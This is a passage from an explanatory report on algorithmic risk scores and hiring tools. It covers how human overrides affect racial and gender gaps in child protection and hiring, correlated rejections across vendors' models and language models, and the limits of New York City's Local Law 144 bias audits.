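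Albright suggests that a recommendation may give elected judges less political cover in racially mixed places. Judges there might also differ in experience or face more competitive elections. Whatever the reason, a court that checked its judges one at a time would find little wrong with most of them and would see the gap only in the combined figures.

### Child protection calls in Allegheny County

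Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the hotline tool whose software fault De-Arteaga and colleagues had used. They compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. After the county told them that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, they repeated their work in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

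| Data | Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original | Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original | Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Corrected | Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected | Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected | Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

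In both versions, the gap is less than half as large with staff as with the tool alone. In the original data, staff decisions were also less unequal than the tool's at all the other cut-offs from 10 to 20 that Cheng and colleagues tried. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and the corrected gap hardly changed from before staff had the tool. In a later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the tool left racial disparities about the same.

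A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily better. An investigation can frighten a family or get it help, and if one group of children really faces more danger, equal investigation rates would leave some of them unprotected. Accuracy doesn't resolve the question, because the tool was 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the original data, but staff were 2 points more accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

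### What the hotline staff said they were doing

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 of the hotline's caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. Most thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services. One caseworker said a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, because privately insured families "go to private therapists", which leaves no trace in the county's records. Another objected that the tool ignored the allegation itself, even if the caller said a father had killed the mother in front of the children.

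Staff also gave old records less weight. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a short account of the same research, quotes a worker who saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and "what's going on today". Black families in the county had more contact with public agencies on average, so discounting old records could narrow the gap even if nobody considered race.

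Five caseworkers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. One, reviewing a report on a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, believed the boy's dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. Others said they never considered race, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome".

These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them three years after the decisions, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff the figures on disparities before asking for their thoughts. And discrimination law gives staff a reason to say they ignore race.

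### Disagreement narrows gaps even when it is random

There is also a duller explanation. Suppose a tool recommends action for a share $s$ of a group. Staff reject a share $h$ of those recommendations and act in a share $l$ of the remaining cases. They end up acting in

$$s(1-h) + (1-s)\,l$$

of all cases. If $h$ and $l$ are the same for both groups, a gap of $s_1 - s_2$ becomes

$$(s_1-s_2)(1-h-l),$$

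which is smaller than before however badly staff choose. If they ignored the tool and tossed a coin, $h$ and $l$ would both be a half and the gap would vanish.

Cheng and colleagues report that staff declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children against the tool's advice, compared with 17.6% of all white children. The tool had recommended investigating many more Black children, so this gap does not by itself show that staff were correcting in favour of Black families. The published counts can be used to calculate override rates as a share of the tool's recommendations instead, treating any score below 15 as advice not to investigate.

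| Tool's advice | Overridden for Black children | Overridden for white children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 31% | 35% |
| Don't investigate | 45% | 40% |

For a given recommendation, staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child. If they had overridden both groups' recommendations at the same average rates, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5, but it fell to 9. The number of overrides was therefore enough to narrow the gap, though the racial pattern in them offset some of the narrowing. That pattern isn't good evidence of bias, because Black children with high scores more often had the very highest scores, which staff needed a supervisor's approval to override.

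The corrected results don't include the same numerical breakdown, but they are compatible with this explanation. Staff would have produced exactly the observed rates if they had overridden 37% of the tool's recommendations to investigate and 23% of its other recommendations, regardless of race. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no difference between groups in how staff overrode the tool.

A narrower gap is weak evidence that the hotline staff corrected a bias in the tool, though it doesn't show that they chose badly. The Kentucky case is more informative because even-handed overrides would have narrowed the 3.3-point gap. It grew to 9.3 points instead, so something about who got the benefit of the recommendation must have caused the increase.

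### A trial in which the score corrected the staff

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial at another child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and could consult a risk score for randomly selected families. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after adjustment for risk. When they had the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often than they did without it, and at a rate similar to that for other low-scoring children.

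Here the score seems to have reduced a disparity that came from people. Grimon and Mills also simulated decisions made by the tool alone, and concluded that it would have subjected Hispanic and low-income children to more investigation than the teams did. The tool and the teams could therefore each correct disparities produced by the other. Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, though, so the result for them rests on few cases, and Grimon and Mills urge caution about it. Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score, so reducing the disparity doesn't appear to have made children less safe.

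### Hiring

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* uses Danish recruiting logs to track how the balance between women and men changed as recruiters worked through candidates. Recruiters filling 58,765 jobs could look at 100 people recommended by software, or skip the list and search the CV database themselves. Each figure below is the rate at which women reached a list divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

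| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – found in a later search | 0.876 |

The study, whose first author works for Jobindex, concludes that people and software together produced the most balanced lists. But recruiters chose when to use the software, partly by how hard the job looked, so the second and third rows cover different jobs. If recruiters skipped the list more often for electricians than for receptionists, the second row would look worse for that reason alone. The ratios also compare candidates with everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications.

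A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. In jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854, so recruiters did move towards balance. They did so even though Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from them. The software may have learned its preference from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos. More balanced lists didn't get fewer positive replies from candidates.

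Other hiring research is less encouraging. Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) studied a large company where the choices people made after the algorithm had run reduced diversity. The Jobindex study also cites an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019), in which people received candidate lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias for some occupations, but the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences. People can also adopt a tool's bias. In a University of Washington experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), biased recommendations from language models altered participants' hiring decisions.

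### Why the results differ

Whether overrides widen or narrow group differences may depend partly on whether staff can see what is wrong with the score. Allegheny County's staff repeatedly handled families with thick public files and high scores, and formed a view about why the scores were high. An individual Kentucky judge had no such pattern to notice, because the gap arose mostly between courts. But staff don't need to see the problem to reduce it, since Jobindex's recruiters narrowed a gender gap they couldn't directly observe.

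It probably matters more whether staff know things that the score leaves out. Hotline staff knew the allegation and could look up the family's records. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of 207 discussions of maltreatment reports in Douglas County, Colorado. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past and lacked context. They mostly ignored middling scores, and only twice changed a decision because of a high one. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, decided within a few minutes on the phone, without the defendant present. Extra information can also carry bias if neighbours or teachers are quicker to report some families than others.

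Recording reasons might discourage careless exceptions, but there is little evidence that it does. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk". In Allegheny County, supervisors had to document why they overrode the tool's most serious warnings, and they still overrode them for 21% of the children concerned. None of these studies compared offices that recorded reasons with similar offices that didn't.

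The number of separate decision-makers may be just as important. Hotline staff sat in one room, asked one another about difficult cases and passed every report to a supervisor. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. Kentucky's judges worked county by county, and some followed the new recommendation far more than others. As a result, treatment was unequal across the state even though it was equal within most courts.

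### Selection rates before and after review

To find out how its staff's overrides affect group differences, an organization needs each group's selection rate before and after human review, for the same applicants. It also needs the number of people staff added and removed in each group, because the rates alone can't distinguish a real correction from a gap that shrank only because staff often disagreed with the tool.

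The deployer can check for this by applying the average override rates to both groups. In the invented example, staff using the unequal tool removed 12 of the 85 people it recommended and added 16 of the 115 it didn't. If staff had overridden the tool at those rates in both groups, the 15-point gap would have shrunk to about 11 points. It shrank to 3, so most of the improvement came from which people staff chose to remove and add. In Allegheny County, the same calculation gives the opposite result.

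The "before" rate has to use the cut-off that staff actually used. If a recruiter stopped after the first 100 of 2,400 ranked names, the rate should be based on each group's share of those 100 rather than of the 1,440 who passed the official cut-off. A large employer should also compare its managers or branches with one another and then combine their figures, because a gap like Kentucky's appears only in the total.

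Some deployers don't have data on group membership. Jobindex stopped asking job seekers for their gender in September 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account, and the researchers had to infer it from first names. An employer can avoid this problem by collecting the information separately, hiding it from recruiters and giving it only to whoever calculates the rates.

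## Whether one vendor's tools reject the same applicants at many employers

An employer that compares selection rates before and after review still sees only its own applicants. The best evidence on how the same people fare elsewhere comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who used pymetrics data to follow 3.4 million applicants through 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. People who applied to several positions got no recommendations more often than they would have if the decisions were independent. It is less clear how much of this came from employers sharing a vendor, or whether anyone missed out on a job because of it.

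### How one test result follows an applicant

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. pymetrics stored the results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so someone who applied to a bank in March and a manufacturer in October played those 12 games only once.

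Clients usually had their own models, but every model used the same kind of game results and took its comparison group from the same database. If two models both gave risk-takers higher scores, they would both give the same cautious applicant a lower one. Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 models were used at more than one company and that 142 pairs of employers shared a model. But very few people applied to two employers with the same model, so nearly all the overlap in the data comes from different models that tended to produce similar results.

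The models recommended 58% of applications on average. The study counts the rest as rejections, because an employer with 2,400 applications for a post is unlikely to look at the ones its software didn't recommend. The evidence on recruiters supports this assumption, but the data don't include what employers did.

### Counting rejections against chance

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the study compares the observed rate with what independent decisions would produce. If the model for position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of applicants, the chance that someone who applies to $k$ positions gets no recommendation is

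$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

If decisions at different positions were independent, the chance of being rejected at all of them would be the product of their rejection rates. This is one term of the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads from tossing differently weighted coins. Suppose the tools for four positions recommend 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of applicants. The chance of failing at all four would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3.6%, so if 1,000 people applied to all four, about 36 would get no recommendation. If 100 get none, that is 64 more than expected.

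Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rate. The last two columns below show a rougher calculation, which assumes every position recommended the same share of applicants.

| Positions applied to | Applicants | Got no recommendation | Expected if each recommends 50% | Expected if each recommends 58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

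The 4% is only about 21 people, but independent decisions would probably have produced none. Further applications also helped less than they would have if the decisions were independent. If every decision were a coin toss, going from four applications to ten would divide the risk of being rejected every time by 64. In the data, the rate fell by a factor of only 2.5.

These figures count positions, not employers. The average employer had 11 positions, so some of the people who failed ten times may have failed several times at the same company. 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, so the data can't show whether another employer rejected them.

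### Is independence a fair comparison?

To check the baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In the reanalysis, two applications counted as coming from the same person if the name and personal characteristics matched. Among these "people", 28.9% of those with four applications got no callback, compared with the 33.3% expected if the companies had decided independently. Over the whole dataset, chance could easily explain the differences ($p$ of 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to centralised scoring.

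That conclusion seems too strong. Kline, Rose and Walters designed their applications to be about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. With real applicants, employers would often reject the same people without sharing any software, as in the earlier example of the missing licence.

Another problem is that people who get a job usually stop applying. People rejected from their first nine applications will therefore be overrepresented among those who submit a tenth, even if each decision was pure luck.

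A simulation in which pymetrics ran its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants avoids this second problem. It gave usable results for 939 people and 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But nobody applies for every kind of job, so Bommasani and colleagues also limited each applicant to models that had scored people with overlapping applications, an average of 145 models. It then took 25 randomly chosen models to bring an applicant's risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

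The figure of 25 applications is an average over applicants, and some would need many more. If only 52 of the 495 models recommend an applicant, that person would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation after 25 random applications, and would need about 60 to bring that chance below 0.1%.

The simulation is good evidence that one vendor's models agree with one another, but it can't show that they are wrong when they agree, because the study did not measure how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. The models may have correctly rejected people who were unsuited to most of these jobs, or they may have repeated the same mistake about them. Other vendors' tools, which may score CVs or interviews instead of games, could agree with one another more or less than these did.

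### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

The study's findings on race don't depend on the independence baseline. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and pymetrics's researchers had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race.

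| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so these counts include a correction for them. Without the correction, the shares of positions would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

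The 26% figure for Black applicants is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives it as a share of applicants. The figure also includes applications that the models recommended. The better measure of harm is the 11,513 missing recommendations, or 29 for every 100 applications that Black candidates sent to the affected positions. The pooled gap between Black and white applicants is less than six points.

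Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Pooling the results can hide such gaps because the two patterns cancel out. Such large reversals must have been rare, however, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling probably hid the problem mainly by averaging large gaps at some positions with small ones at many others. New York City's guidance for auditors appears to call for the same kind of pooling.

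The models did not receive applicants' names or race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it. Smith interviewed Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, in *Q&A* (2026). Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a friend had pointed out to her that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She also suspects that clients trained their models on employees who weren't very diverse. But she says the study has no causal evidence. Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) reports that pymetrics's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

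About 60% of applicants gave no race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out many people and positions, and they think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. The estimates could also be off in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force.

### With a fixed number of jobs

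Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that sharing an algorithm shuts more people out. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. When they do share one, the second firm hires the first firm's runner-up, because the top candidate has already taken a job. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model described earlier, in which a shared algorithm can make hiring worse.

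The paper's smallest example has two firms and three candidates, with every ranking equally likely. A given candidate has a one in three chance of being hired by neither firm, whether the firms share a ranking or rank separately. She is left out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings.

Sharing an algorithm can still change who misses out. Depending on what one assumes about the algorithms, it can make the exclusion of a whole group more likely or less likely, or leave the likelihood unchanged. Sharing might endanger whole groups because one biased algorithm is more likely than 90 algorithms with the same bias. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that a group can also miss out without any algorithm ranking it last, because someone who comes second on every list may never get an offer.

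This argument is about jobs, whereas the pymetrics study measured recommendations. Recommendations aren't in fixed supply, so models that agree can reduce the number of people who get at least one. Hedden and Raghavan don't think this matters much. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has argued against monoculture in several papers. In an unpublished one, she says an applicant has a chance only if a person will consider her. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They seem right that most applicants care far more about getting a job than about getting a recommendation. If so, even a perfect measurement of overlapping recommendations wouldn't settle how much harm a shared tool does.

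But Hedden and Raghavan's model assumes that candidates apply to every firm and that firms fill every post, and both simplifications could matter. As they acknowledge, real applicants send a limited number of applications, and firms that all pursue the same few people may leave posts empty.

Their reply about repeated exclusion doesn't apply well to pymetrics. They argue that the same people needn't be rejected every year, because any decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent performance at work. Separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. If two firms, each with one job, rank three candidates A, B, C and C, B, A, neither hires B, even if both reverse their rankings the next year.

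Pymetrics's models used only game results, which stayed the same for 330 days, so an applicant who earned a new qualification in that time would have got the same score from the same model. Hedden and Raghavan say that objections about applicants' lack of control target a caricature, an algorithm that uses only features nobody can change. Pymetrics's tool came close to that for almost eleven months at a time. Long unemployment uses up savings and can damage health, so even if the total number of people without jobs stays the same, it matters whether the same people are unemployed for a year or many people are unemployed for a month each.

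### What separate judgements add

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that employers who judge separately bring more information to the market. In their simulations, firms that made independent estimates of 1,000 candidates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. The best results came from averaging all the firms' estimates into a single shared score. This suggests that a shared tool could outperform separate ones, but someone would first have to collect every firm's judgement, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt is practical.

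A shared tool's mistakes may also go uncorrected. If it initially underrates a good candidate and every employer follows its score, nobody hires her and finds out that the score was wrong. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms that started with independent information again did better than firms that shared a single set of it. Pooling all the information produced the best hires.

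They note that a few users who don't strictly follow the software can provide enough variety for everyone to learn. This gives overrides a benefit that the accuracy studies didn't measure. A recruiter who hires a low-scoring applicant learns about someone the tool would have excluded, and even a bad hire can improve the score. But the benefit is lost unless someone records how the hire turned out and tells the vendor.

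### Whether changing vendors helps

Employers could try to avoid rejecting the same applicants by buying from different vendors. This may work less well as more hiring software relies on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

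Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because a mistaken human rating makes every model appear to have made the same error. In a simulation, firms then interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job.

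| How 20 firms choose | Applicants with no interview anywhere |
|---|---|
| All use the same language model | 75% |
| Use a mix of language models | About 20% |
| At random, independently | 0.3% |

The first and last figures follow from the set-up. Using a mix of models removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more than independent choices would. Some of the remaining 20% were presumably poor matches for the job.

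The results changed when Kim and colleagues gave 30 firms one job each and let 60 applicants compete for them, so that half would go without a job under any arrangement. When the firms shared a single model, the applicants who got jobs were happier with them, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. But the firms were less likely to hire the people whom human raters had scored highest. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which hurts determined applicants but helps those without the time to send 30 applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

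Models from different developers can share the same biases. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten such language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The models repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. Post-training raised the share of candidates passed over by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%.

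Much of the new agreement probably came from the models getting better at judging skills and degrees, which employers would want. But Bone and colleagues also gave the same candidate different names and graduation dates to suggest a different race, sex or age. The share of candidates whom every model passed over ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across these groups. Skills and work history can't explain that range, which came mainly from bias against older candidates.

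Models from different developers can also share racial preferences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models using paired CVs, found that racial bias had reversed between older and newer models. The reversal appeared in models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and only one of the 14 still favoured names associated with white people. An employer that switched from one of these companies' models to another's might therefore get the same bias.

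These experiments tested the underlying models. Vendors add their own instructions, data and cut-offs, which could make their products more similar or more different. Products sold under different brand names may still make the same decisions, so an employer that wants a second opinion would have to compare two products' decisions on the same applicants.

### Letting chance decide some cases

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for deliberately varying who is chosen. They borrow the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person can have a claim to something scarce even if she doesn't get it, and that a lottery respects her claim by giving her a chance. They add that organisations which always choose the same people can't learn about anyone else.

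An invented example shows what this could cost. Ten employers share a ranking of 1,000 applicants, and each can interview 100. If all of them follow the ranking, the same 100 people get ten interviews each. Now suppose that each employer interviews the top 90 and fills its last ten places by lottery from the next 100 people on the list. Someone in the lottery has a 10% chance at each employer, and her chance of at least one interview is

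$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

About 155 people now get an interview somewhere, though the applicants ranked 91st to 100th lose the certainty they had before.

How much a lottery reduces accuracy depends on how well the score predicts success among applicants in this range. Suppose the chance of passing the interview falls steadily from 40% for the 91st applicant to 30% for the 190th. The next ten on the list would produce 3.95 passes on average, while ten of these 100 chosen by lottery would produce 3.5. Each employer would lose about one successful candidate every two rounds. If the chance of passing fell to 10% instead, the loss would be about three times as large. A lottery among all 1,000 applicants could lose many more successful candidates.

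Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when candidates aren't equally qualified. Even if fairness requires giving people chances in proportion to their merit, a strict ranking may come closer to that than a lottery with equal odds. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer than tossing a coin. This is a good objection to drawing lots among all applicants, but a weaker one to a lottery among those near the cut-off, whose scores are similar and may be too imprecise to separate them.

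Employers may also have a selfish reason to randomise. Bana advises them to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, because jobs change faster than the algorithms that screen for them. This would provide evidence about applicants the algorithm would have rejected, which employers normally lack because they only see outcomes for the applicants they select (the "selective labels" problem).

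### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful comparison would follow the same applicants through employers that share a vendor and employers that don't. Suppose 1,000 people apply to two employers that each reject 40%. If the employers decided independently, they would have 160 rejected applicants in common. Suppose pairs with different vendors have 220 in common, and pairs with the same vendor have 280. Of those 280, 60 come from ordinary agreement about applicants and another 60 from using the same vendor. The pairs would have to offer similar jobs, or the difference might come from the jobs.

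Researchers would then need to know who found work and how long it took. Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments in which employers move towards or away from a shared tool. If Hedden and Raghavan's argument is right, when several large employers in one city adopt the same tool, the number of applicants still without a job a year later should hardly change compared with similar cities. If the worry about repeated exclusion is right, more people should have very long searches, even if the average search doesn't get longer. Randomly admitting some rejected applicants would also show whether the people the tool kept rejecting could have done the work.

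Nobody seems to have a dataset that shows what happened to the same applicants at several employers. US employers with at least 100 staff report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC each year, but those reports contain only totals. The pymetrics data follow individuals but end with the tool's recommendation, so they don't show who was hired. Researchers would have to link a vendor's records to employers' hiring records and, for people hired elsewhere, to tax or employment data.

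pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the agreement gave the researchers access only until the end of 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They want agencies to consider using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

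## Whether audits and monitoring find problems in widely used tools

pymetrics volunteered its data, but New York City has tried compulsion. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers must have some hiring tools tested for bias every year and publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to demand such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of its effects. The published audits often contain low impact ratios. But an employer can avoid the audit at little risk, and the rules allow an audit to miss a large disparity at the very employer that posts it.

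The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or sell the tool, and can't work for the vendor or the employer or have a financial stake in either. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial or ethnic groups, and for each combination of the two, so a full audit has 23 ratios. The employer posts a summary on its website.

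The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law does not require employers to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply. Failing to publish the results breaks the law even if the tool treats everyone equally.

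### Saying that a person decides

The law covers only software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under DCWP's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the score alone;
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

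If an employer gives a score 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each, the tool needs an audit. If the employer weights all three equally, the tool no longer needs one because the score doesn't outweigh either of the other criteria, though it still has a large effect on who gets an interview.

Most recruiters don't use percentages, which makes the test harder to apply. The recruiter with 2,400 applications rejected 2,300 people on the score alone, so her tool should count. But her employer could sincerely say that she chooses interviewees by reading their CVs and uses the score as a guide. Nobody outside the company could contradict this without seeing which files she opened.

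*Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use the same model and only one of them will need an audit, because the requirement depends on how each describes its own process. Some employers told applicants that they don't rely solely on automated tools, but the law still applies if the score carries the most weight. The law doesn't cover software that searches a CV database or picks people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

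European data protection law creates a similar temptation, but an employer in New York has even less to prove. It doesn't have to record why it thinks its tool falls outside New York's law, or tell anyone that it thinks so.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

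These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may have ignored the law, but it may also use no such tool, or believe that its tool isn't covered. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer without an audit has broken the law. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law had been enforced for only a few months.

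Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for audits for *Auditing the Audits*, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not score anybody. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for just 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

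Employers have a good financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and an audit with low ratios would be useful evidence against the employer. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. The published audits may therefore show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

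Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers had reacted to the law by avoiding the tools, even though the city was not yet enforcing it. No law requires an annual bias audit of human recruiters, so whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the software.

### What the ratios leave out

*Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 published ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, the usual warning level. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can contain many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios each would include at least one low ratio.

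Many of the low ratios could be accidents of small numbers. DCWP's rule includes a sample audit in which 7 of 17 Native American women pass, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more pass would have raised it to 0.90. In Gerchick and colleagues' data, every low ratio involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone. In about 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

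Missing data could hide larger problems. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations leave such people out. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group pass, and $x$ other people gave no race. If all of them belonged to this group, its true selection rate $s$ could be anywhere in the range

$$\frac{k}{n+x} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{k+x}{n+x}.$$

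If 45 of 100 Black applicants pass and the race of 50 other people is unknown, the Black pass rate could be as low as 30% (if all 50 are Black and failed) or as high as 63% (if all 50 are Black and passed). If 60% of white applicants pass, the published ratio of 0.75 could be as low as 0.50 or as high as 1.06. Gerchick and colleagues applied this deliberately extreme assumption to every audit with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead spread the missing people across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

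The audit may also use the wrong cut-off. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no recommendations, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but employers rarely interview the whole top half. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply and half of each group scores above the median. The audit's ratio is 1.00, which means the groups did equally well. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 75 of them belong to the first group, it interviews 15% of the first group and 5% of the second, a ratio of 0.33.

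An audit of scores also leaves out what recruiters do with them. If a tool scores groups equally but managers make most of their exceptions for one group, the audit will still show a ratio of 1.00, even if the final ratio is 0.74, as it was for the hypothetical employer. The rule is less clear about tools that select people. Its definition counts candidates who "move forward", and its example counts those the employer picks for interview after using the tool, so the figures could include the effects of human review. But the rule doesn't require separate figures for before and after review, so a reader can't tell whether staff widened or narrowed a gap.

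Audits of new tools with little historical data can use test data instead, and New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no standard for it. One audit that Gerchick and colleagues read used scores from a random number generator. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Readers can learn almost nothing from audits like these about how a tool treats applicants, although only 16% of reports used test data.

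### How pooling hides a disparity

DCWP lets an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The employers need not be hiring for similar jobs, and the rule sets no minimum share of the data that must come from the employer that posts the audit.

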